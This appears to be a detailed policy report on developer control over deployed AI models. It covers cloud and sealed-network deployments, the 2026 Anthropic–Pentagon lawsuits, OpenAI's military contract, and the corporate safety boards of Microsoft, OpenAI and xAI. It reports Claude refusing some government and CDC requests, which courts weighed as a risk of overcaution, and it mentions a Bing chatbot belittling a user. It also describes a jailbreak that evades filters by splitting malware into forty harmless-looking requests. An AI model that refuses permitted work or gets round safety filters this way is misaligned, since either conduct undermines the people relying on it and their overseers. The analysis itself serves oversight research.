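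### Four ways to deliver a model

Developers commonly provide a model through their own service, through a cloud service, by delivering it to a customer's sealed network, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A sealed network, which armed forces use for classified work, has no connection to the developer.

In the table, D marks what a company has documented, I marks what follows from the arrangement, and U marks what the companies have not disclosed in their public documentation. The cloud column describes Claude on Bedrock.

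| Power | Developer's own service | Cloud company's service | Sealed customer network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train behaviour | At any time (I) | Before delivery, then by supplying new versions (I) | Before delivery, then only if the customer installs a new version (I) | Before publication (I) |
| Keep the weights | Yes (I) | AWS has a copy that Anthropic cannot reach (D) | The customer has a copy (I) | Anyone can have a copy (I) |
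| Approve release | Yes (I) | Anthropic decides whether to supply a model (I), and AWS when to offer it (D) | The developer decides whether to supply it, and the customer when to use it (I) | Once only (I) |
| Set instructions and filters | Yes (D) | Anthropic's classifiers apply to Fable (D), but who can change them on Bedrock is unclear (U) | Depends on the contract (U) | No (I) |
| See logs | Usually, for 30 days (D) | No (D) | Only what the customer hands over (I) | No (I) |
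| Change or withdraw a version | Yes (I) | By asking AWS (D), which may or may not have to agree (U) | By asking the customer (I) | No, though it can publish a better version (I) |
| Cut off a user | Yes (D) | AWS can (D), but whether Anthropic can make it do so is unclear (U) | The customer decides (I) | No (I) |

The cloud column would be quite different for Claude in Foundry, because Anthropic runs that service and would have most of the powers it has on its own.

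The timing of new versions matters for safety because a new version may contain a fix. New Claude models typically reach Claude Platform on AWS the day Anthropic releases them, but reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule. Retirement dates also depend on the platform. Foundry follows Anthropic's dates, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google sets its own dates for the versions it runs, so a model could stay in use there after Anthropic had retired it elsewhere.

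### A fault found three weeks after release

Suppose a university researcher finds that a model will write working malware if the user splits the job into forty innocent-looking requests. The model has been out for three weeks. Filters that check one request at a time miss the problem.

The researcher can report a safety problem to the developer no matter where the model is running. Anthropic, for example, takes such reports by email and has a bounty programme for weaknesses in its classifiers. What happens after a report depends on the arrangement between the developer and the firm running the model.

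When the developer runs the model on its own service, it can start responding the same day. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so its investigators could search back to the model's release for anyone else who had used the trick. If the researcher had taken three months to find it, the logs of the earliest cases would be gone. The developer could suspend the accounts responsible and, if necessary, take the model down within hours. Building a better filter might take days, and retraining the model would probably take weeks.

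Some customers are exempt from logging, an arrangement called *zero data retention*, so the investigators could not search their past requests. OpenAI can restore logging and human review for particular customers to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify them in writing, which would warn a guilty customer.

If the model is Fable on Bedrock, AWS might learn of the problem before Anthropic does. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems search the stored traffic for abuse, and that AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not respond to its questions. It does not commit AWS to telling Anthropic what the searches find. An earlier version allowed AWS to share classifier statistics, but not prompts, with developers. The current version leaves this out. So if the researcher reports to Anthropic, Anthropic has to ask AWS to look for other cases.

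A developer can get a model withdrawn from another company's service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on AWS. Three days after the model's launch on 9 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access because of a US export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The model has since returned. AWS had little reason to resist a request backed by the government, but it might act more slowly if Anthropic alone thought the model dangerous and large customers wanted to keep using it.

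On a sealed network, only the customer can act, and it can switch the model off very quickly. If the researcher's report reaches the developer, the developer can warn the customer and prepare a corrected version. The customer then has to bring it in, test it and install it, which could take weeks or months. If the customer's own staff discover the fault, secrecy rules may prevent them from telling the developer, which would leave the developer's other customers at risk.

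A developer that has published the weights can warn people and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete the old copies, and someone who wants to write malware will keep one. Cloud companies can still stop offering the model, but they may have few records of its past use. For example, AWS exempts gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic that applies to most OpenAI models on Bedrock. The main counterargument is that outside researchers can examine published weights closely and may find a fault sooner, and that careful users can correct their own copies without waiting for the developer.

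### Why customers want to keep the developer out

Customers often choose a cloud company's service because the developer cannot see what they do there. When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier Claude models, the data had never left AWS.

Many customers objected. A health company might have the agreement with AWS that US law requires for sharing patient data, but not one with Anthropic. One German user expected the change to rule out the model for many European companies. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between customers and developers, and worried that US authorities could demand the stored data. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*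 reported that even Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. In a Reddit post quoted by InfoQ (2026), someone who works with Dutch financial firms wrote that one client, a big bank, does not allow Claude in Foundry because Anthropic processes the data there.

Amazon's own staff do the reviewing in its current system, which addresses part of this objection. But some organisations cannot let any outsider read their prompts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these include firms that handle privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety.

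Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that search for misuse without showing the content to their staff. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, except that OpenAI also receives a signal giving the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to restrict the customer, who can appeal by choosing to share the evidence.

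Anthropic's system works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because it warns the customer, who is the victim. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic's published description does not make clear whether its own staff also receive the warnings. OpenAI's signal reduces the problem of alerting the culprit, but OpenAI's staff may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital or a bank without reading the customer's requests. A legitimate security firm that tests its clients' defences could look very much like an attacker.

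Anthropic planned to introduce its system in stages from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its real-time classifiers still apply to these customers. But in the malware example, neither Anthropic nor AWS could search these customers' past requests for the forty-step trick.

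Customers also worry about continuity of service. Virtualization Review (2026) treated the June withdrawal as a warning that access to the strongest models is fragile. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 in the model's first three days lost access with almost no notice, though Claude Opus 4.8 kept working and could serve as a backup.

A customer that wants more certainty can insist on its own copy of the weights. It can then keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has a dispute with a government, but the developer can no longer withdraw a dangerous version. A less drastic solution would be a contract that lets the developer withdraw a dangerous version at once but guarantees a long notice period for ordinary retirements, as EU financial firms already need when they leave a supplier of critical technology. The contract would also have to settle which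 company decides that a version is dangerous.

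## What did the Pentagon agreements and lawsuits of 2026 show about developers' control?

In early 2026 the Pentagon was running Claude on classified networks that Anthropic could not reach, and the two fell out over who should decide what the military used it for. The dispute led to two lawsuits. Both sides had to tell the judges who could see, change or stop the model, so the court papers describe a developer's control over a sealed network in unusual detail. (The papers call the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

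### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through companies that partner with Anthropic. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

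In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave separate reasons for the two limits. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and said Anthropic had offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

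A manufacturer might put a limit like the one on weapons on any product that isn't ready for a dangerous job. The surveillance limit depends more on a view of what the law ought to be, so the Pentagon had a better argument that elected officials should decide it. But Anthropic also gave a technical reason for that limit, warning the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

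Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing either limit. Claude Gov lacked the filters that can block requests to the commercial models. It had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

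Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own staff, who wanted to show that the company was no threat to the military. But the government did not dispute them in the end, though it had strong reason to.

The limits probably still had some effect. Officials and contractors usually try to obey agreements they have signed, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have spent months trying to remove terms that made no difference.

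### Palantir and the strike on Minab

Palantir, a software company and defence contractor, was one of Anthropic's partners, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*. In this kind of arrangement, Anthropic supplies the model, the partner agrees to Anthropic's usage policy and builds the model into its own product, and the military runs the product. Anthropic then depends largely on the partner to learn how people use Claude. A partner that earns its money from the military has little reason to report a breach of the policy.

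In one example from the court record, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The Pentagon later held this against Anthropic, but the government did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. One would expect a developer that can't look at the logs to raise the matter with a supplier, as the executive did.

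American strikes on Iran began at the end of February, and Claude reportedly helped analyse intelligence and plan operations. Palantir's Maven system, which the military used to help select targets, reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. He said a human makes the final decision.

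Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. So it is not clear whether Claude contributed.

Amodei's ignorance is consistent with the court evidence, and it matters for safety whatever caused the strike. An airline that loses an aircraft can expect the manufacturer to help find out why. But if Claude had misread a satellite image or an old database entry, Anthropic could not have found the error and corrected it in the next version unless the Pentagon or Palantir had shared the details.

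### What the Pentagon wanted

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to stop all business with Anthropic, though he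 expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the point to the court on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

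Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have seen this as a concession, since the limits otherwise had no exceptions. But it is the closest the company came to asking for the final say in an operation, and a commander under attack could not sensibly wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic would still have had no technical way to stop a commander who went ahead without calling.

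The Pentagon had a better argument about the next version of a model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas put it to Anthropic's lawyer at a hearing in May. He said it hardly mattered whether the risk lay in the current model or in the one the military would need three months later, because AI changes so fast. If a developer trains its next model to refuse more requests, the military has to accept the refusals, keep using an older model or switch supplier. A refusal might also appear only in a rare situation that nobody had tested.

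The Pentagon had some protection against this. The military and the cloud companies test every new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Because a new model completely replaces the old one, Anthropic could not make a small change unnoticed overnight. Anthropic won the point in the California court because the government gave no evidence that the tests were inadequate, but this does not prove that they would catch a deliberately hidden restriction.

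The argument also applies to every other developer, since they all train their models and nobody can fully inspect the result. A contract does not solve the problem, because a developer could agree to "all lawful uses" and still train its next model to refuse some of them. The government conceded this when it told the court that it feared secret changes regardless of its contractual rights.

Supporters of the Pentagon also saw a question of principle. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides differed over whether a developer may exclude a whole category of use before agreeing to supply a model.

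The two sides' positions were already close by the time the Pentagon acted. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designations, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close", according to an email quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. The only change Michael still required was to the clause on bulk data collection, where he wanted "in accordance with" the law instead of "only as permitted under" it. The difference could matter because a lot of surveillance is neither expressly permitted nor forbidden, and the Pentagon's wording would arguably have allowed it where Anthropic's would not.

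### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws on the same day. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a challenge to a designation under one law goes to a federal trial court, while a challenge under the other goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first designation in California on 27 August 2026. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, and she found no sensible reason to think it would turn to sabotage when it failed to get its way.

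Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude after deployment, so the main concern in the memo was unfounded. She observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the risk from a new version of Claude was not unique to Anthropic. Nor was it urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new Claude model.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written this one instead, while negotiating the contract. Lin still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic in the normal way. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's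 Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation two to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

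On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to do something. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract.

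The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly raised an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and it refused some of the agency's prompts.

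The majority mentioned restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, while Lin described the two limits as purely contractual. Both can be right, because training may make Claude refuse some requests even though Anthropic had no technical way to make sure the military respected those two limits.

The courts disagreed more directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon acted against it only when the negotiations failed. Lin had considered much the same timeline but given more weight to public events. Hegseth made his announcement the day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

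Henderson would have struck down the second designation too. She thought that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which appears to be a slip.)

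Her warning seems justified. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company could now count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends out updates. A definition this broad would cover nearly every software supplier, so we can learn little from the label about how much control a particular supplier has. But the majority did identify a real power, since a developer with no access to a deployed model still decided how that model behaves and will decide how the next one does.

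Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the decision is overturned, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement

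OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic. It described the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added stronger wording on surveillance. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI published what it called the relevant contract language, and several of the powers it claims do not appear there.

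| What OpenAI claims | What the published contract language contains |
|---|---|
| Nobody will use its models to direct autonomous weapons | A ban on independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Nobody will use its models for mass surveillance of Americans | Since 2 March, a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data that the government buys |
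| The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones | Nothing on this |
| OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack, at its full discretion | Only a general reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols" |
| OpenAI staff with security clearance are "in the loop" | Nothing on this |
| OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | Nothing on this, though OpenAI says it could do so "as with any contract" |
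| Today's laws and policies keep applying even if the government changes them | The names of several laws and the date of one Pentagon directive, but no statement that later changes have no effect |

The missing terms may well be elsewhere in the contract, but the public has only OpenAI's word for them. These terms would give OpenAI control while the military is using its models.

The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. If the Pentagon changed its policy so that some weapon no longer needed human control, the clause as published would probably not forbid using OpenAI's model to direct that weapon. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. This barrier is useful but might be incomplete, because a model in the cloud could choose targets and send the list to a weapon that needs no further instructions.

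The surveillance clause is firmer. It covers the purchase of commercial data, one of Amodei's main concerns, and OpenAI says intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. However, the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an analyst who collected Americans' messages while investigating a foreign target could argue that the collection was unintentional.

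The published contract language also does not settle who would have to give way if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI claims full discretion over the safety stack. If a filter stopped an officer from planning a lawful cyberattack because the request resembled a crime, OpenAI could say that the filter is its decision, and the Pentagon could say that it is entitled to the service.

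Amodei attacked the deal in an internal memo that The Information obtained. Lin's ruling quotes him as calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He knew the technology and the Pentagon's demands well, but he was also a competitor writing within hours of losing the customer. Techdirt also criticised the agreement, quoting a CNBC report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations are good or bad.

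Altman's remark is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the company claims power over types of use but not over individual operations. Amodei had similarly said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations. The two criticisms don't show whether OpenAI's filters work on classified requests, and neither does OpenAI's account. The company published it the day after the deal, and it describes how the system was supposed to work. Better evidence would be a case in which a filter blocked a military request and the Pentagon accepted the result, but any record of that would probably be classified.

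If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon gave the company more technical power than Anthropic had. Michael had feared a supplier that could change how its system behaved during an operation. Anthropic could not do that with Claude Gov, but a company that runs and updates its own filters presumably can. The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to let it use the system for all lawful purposes, which suggests the Pentagon cared more about who set the rules than about who had access to the system. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's filters could make OpenAI a supply chain risk too.

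### Who held which power, and when?

The table combines the court evidence on Claude with OpenAI's own account of its agreement.

| Moment | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's models under its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training a version | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Deciding whether to supply it | Anthropic, though Hegseth threatened to compel it | OpenAI |
| Testing and approving it | The Pentagon and cloud companies | Not disclosed |
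| Seeing requests during use | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | OpenAI's filters, and perhaps its cleared staff |
| Blocking a request during use | The model's trained refusals, with no way for Anthropic to step in | OpenAI, through filters that it can update |
| Switching the model off | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | Not disclosed |
| Responding to a breach | Anthropic could complain, if it found out, but could not remove the model | OpenAI could end the contract |
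| Moving to the next version | Anthropic built it and the Pentagon decided whether to install it | OpenAI builds it, but who decides when to install it is not disclosed |

Anthropic therefore had real power until it handed over a model, and again when the Pentagon wanted a new one. Between those points, the Pentagon had control in practice. Anthropic could not have stopped an operation that was under way, although Hegseth described its limits as a veto over operations. OpenAI accepted looser limits on what the Pentagon may do and, by its own account, got more power to enforce them.

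Suppose an officer starts an overnight job that tracks every American who attended a protest, using location data bought from phone apps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both prohibit this. Claude might refuse, but if it did not, the job would finish and Anthropic might learn of it from the press months later. With OpenAI's model, a filter might block the job or alert an engineer with the right clearance. OpenAI has not explained whether that engineer could stop the job before it finished without asking the Pentagon.

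## Do joint safety boards and parent-company committees hold when another company runs the product?

Even if an OpenAI engineer can block a job for the Pentagon, that engineer still works for the company the Pentagon is paying. Some AI companies have given safety decisions to a board shared with a partner or to a committee of a controlling organisation, which moves those decisions further from the people who want a product released. Such a body can do little unless it hears about a release beforehand, has the power to stop it, and is independent enough to use that power.

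### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most advanced models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before it went into a product. Staff from both companies prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of testers' attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and other limits.

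Microsoft described the board without explaining who sat on it, how it reached decisions or what happened if the companies disagreed. A deadlock would stop a release only if the rules required the model to wait until the board agreed. Both companies also stood to gain from most releases, so any second opinion the board offered would not be disinterested.

### The test in India

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without their knowledge. The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).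 Windows Central noted that The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported the lack of approval.

Microsoft changed its account of its chat tests in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and its spokesman told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4.

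That confirmation establishes which model Microsoft used. The claims that OpenAI objected and that the board did not give approval still depend on the journalists' sources, although two separate newsrooms reported the lack of approval.

Microsoft's 2023 paper gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that the board had reviewed. The board may have reviewed it for the public launch, but people in India had already been using an early version by then.

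There is a reasonable case for testing a chatbot on a small number of real users. After Bing's chatbot disturbed a New York Times journalist in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such faults would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But that doesn't justify skipping the review, in which a board could have asked whether to tell the users and who would read their complaints.

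Fortune (2023) reported that Gupta, a user in India, had a similar experience with an earlier version of Microsoft's chatbot months before the launch. When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of the conversation, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". That version may not have been running on GPT-4, but the trial had revealed the fault, and the chatbot still had it when Microsoft launched it.

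OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the launch that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched it anyway. OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft presumably did not need OpenAI to give it access before releasing one. The joint board was also a private arrangement, and no regulator could penalise a company for bypassing it, whereas the NRC can penalise a reactor owner for transferring a licence without consent.

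### Who at OpenAI knew?

The accounts of what OpenAI knew about the Indian test are hard to reconcile. Someone at OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, yet nobody told the company's leadership when it went ahead. Perhaps a few staff knew and did not pass it on. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

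The deployment was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. He soon returned after most of the staff protested. The test was about a year old by the time of the dismissal, and removing Altman would not have stopped Microsoft from running another.

OpenAI may have avoided the joint board as well. Elon Musk sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and at the trial in May 2026 jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she said Altman was not truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety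 review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Murati's evidence carries more weight than Molo's claim. Molo was arguing for Musk, who owned a competitor and wanted to win his case. Murati was in a position to know, and she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart. If she is right, the review had the same weakness as the American rule on changes to reactors, because anyone who could declare the review unnecessary could avoid it.

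It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The partnership does, and Microsoft (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI in February that it keeps an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and access to its models. Microsoft also runs its own reviews. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company rates its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, on a scale from low to critical. These reviews may be more thorough than the joint board's were, but Microsoft is reviewing products it wants to sell.

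### Grok and its owner

Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies, so either could at least object to what the other did. Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is affiliated with X, the social network where Grok is offered. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* describes xAI as now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

Common ownership makes some safety decisions easier. If a new version of Grok began producing harmful images, xAI could retrain it or change its filters while X removed the images and suspended the users responsible. A shared owner could order all of this in one day, without the negotiations that Anthropic might need with a cloud company.

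If xAI's engineers wanted to withdraw an image tool and X's managers wanted to keep it because it attracted users, the companies' shared owner would decide and could side with either. Outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. An investigator would therefore have to find out who ordered each change to the safeguards and whether anyone at xAI or X could have refused. The product's name would do little to show who made those decisions, especially after a merger.

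### A nonprofit in control of OpenAI

OpenAI's own structure is meant to prevent an owner's financial interest from deciding safety questions. In October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation still controls the company because a special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

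The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's restructuring plan and let it go ahead on conditions. The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. The conditions appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in a matching statement from Delaware, summarised in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, has checked each condition.

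| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model | The contract that gives it this power is not public |
| Grounds for decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security issue |
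| Membership | The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director must stay off the company's board | Other directors can sit on both boards |
| Information | The chair can observe the company's board meetings | Staff may not tell the board about a problem |
| Resources | The company must give the Foundation the staff and support it reasonably needs, free of charge | The support agreement is not public |
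| Attorneys general | They get regular meetings, advance notice of major changes in governance and the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense | They would probably have to go to court to enforce the terms |

The attorneys general can monitor OpenAI and sue it, but the terms do not let them stop a release themselves. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", Not For Private Gain reported after the agreement. A lawsuit might force OpenAI to respect the committee's powers in future, but would seldom be quick enough to prevent a particular launch.

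Some press reports, including Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), say the committee has "final authority" over new models. That would satisfy the American nuclear test if the company's managers cannot reverse the committee's decisions. The missing definition could still weaken the committee's authority. A committee might be able to halt a model that helps people make weapons but not one that makes lonely users dependent on it, if the company classed dependence as a product design issue. AmerGen's owners could similarly have disagreed about whether a repair budget was a safety decision.

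### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and he recalled no resistance from the company. His testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no such evidence and that the nonprofit's control was therefore "illusory".

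Kolter's testimony is better evidence than an organisation chart or a list of powers. He was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, so he had reason to present it well, but he was under oath and colleagues could contradict him. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay that let a competitor launch first. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so one or both of the requests may date from the earlier arrangement.

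The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much.

### How independent are its members?

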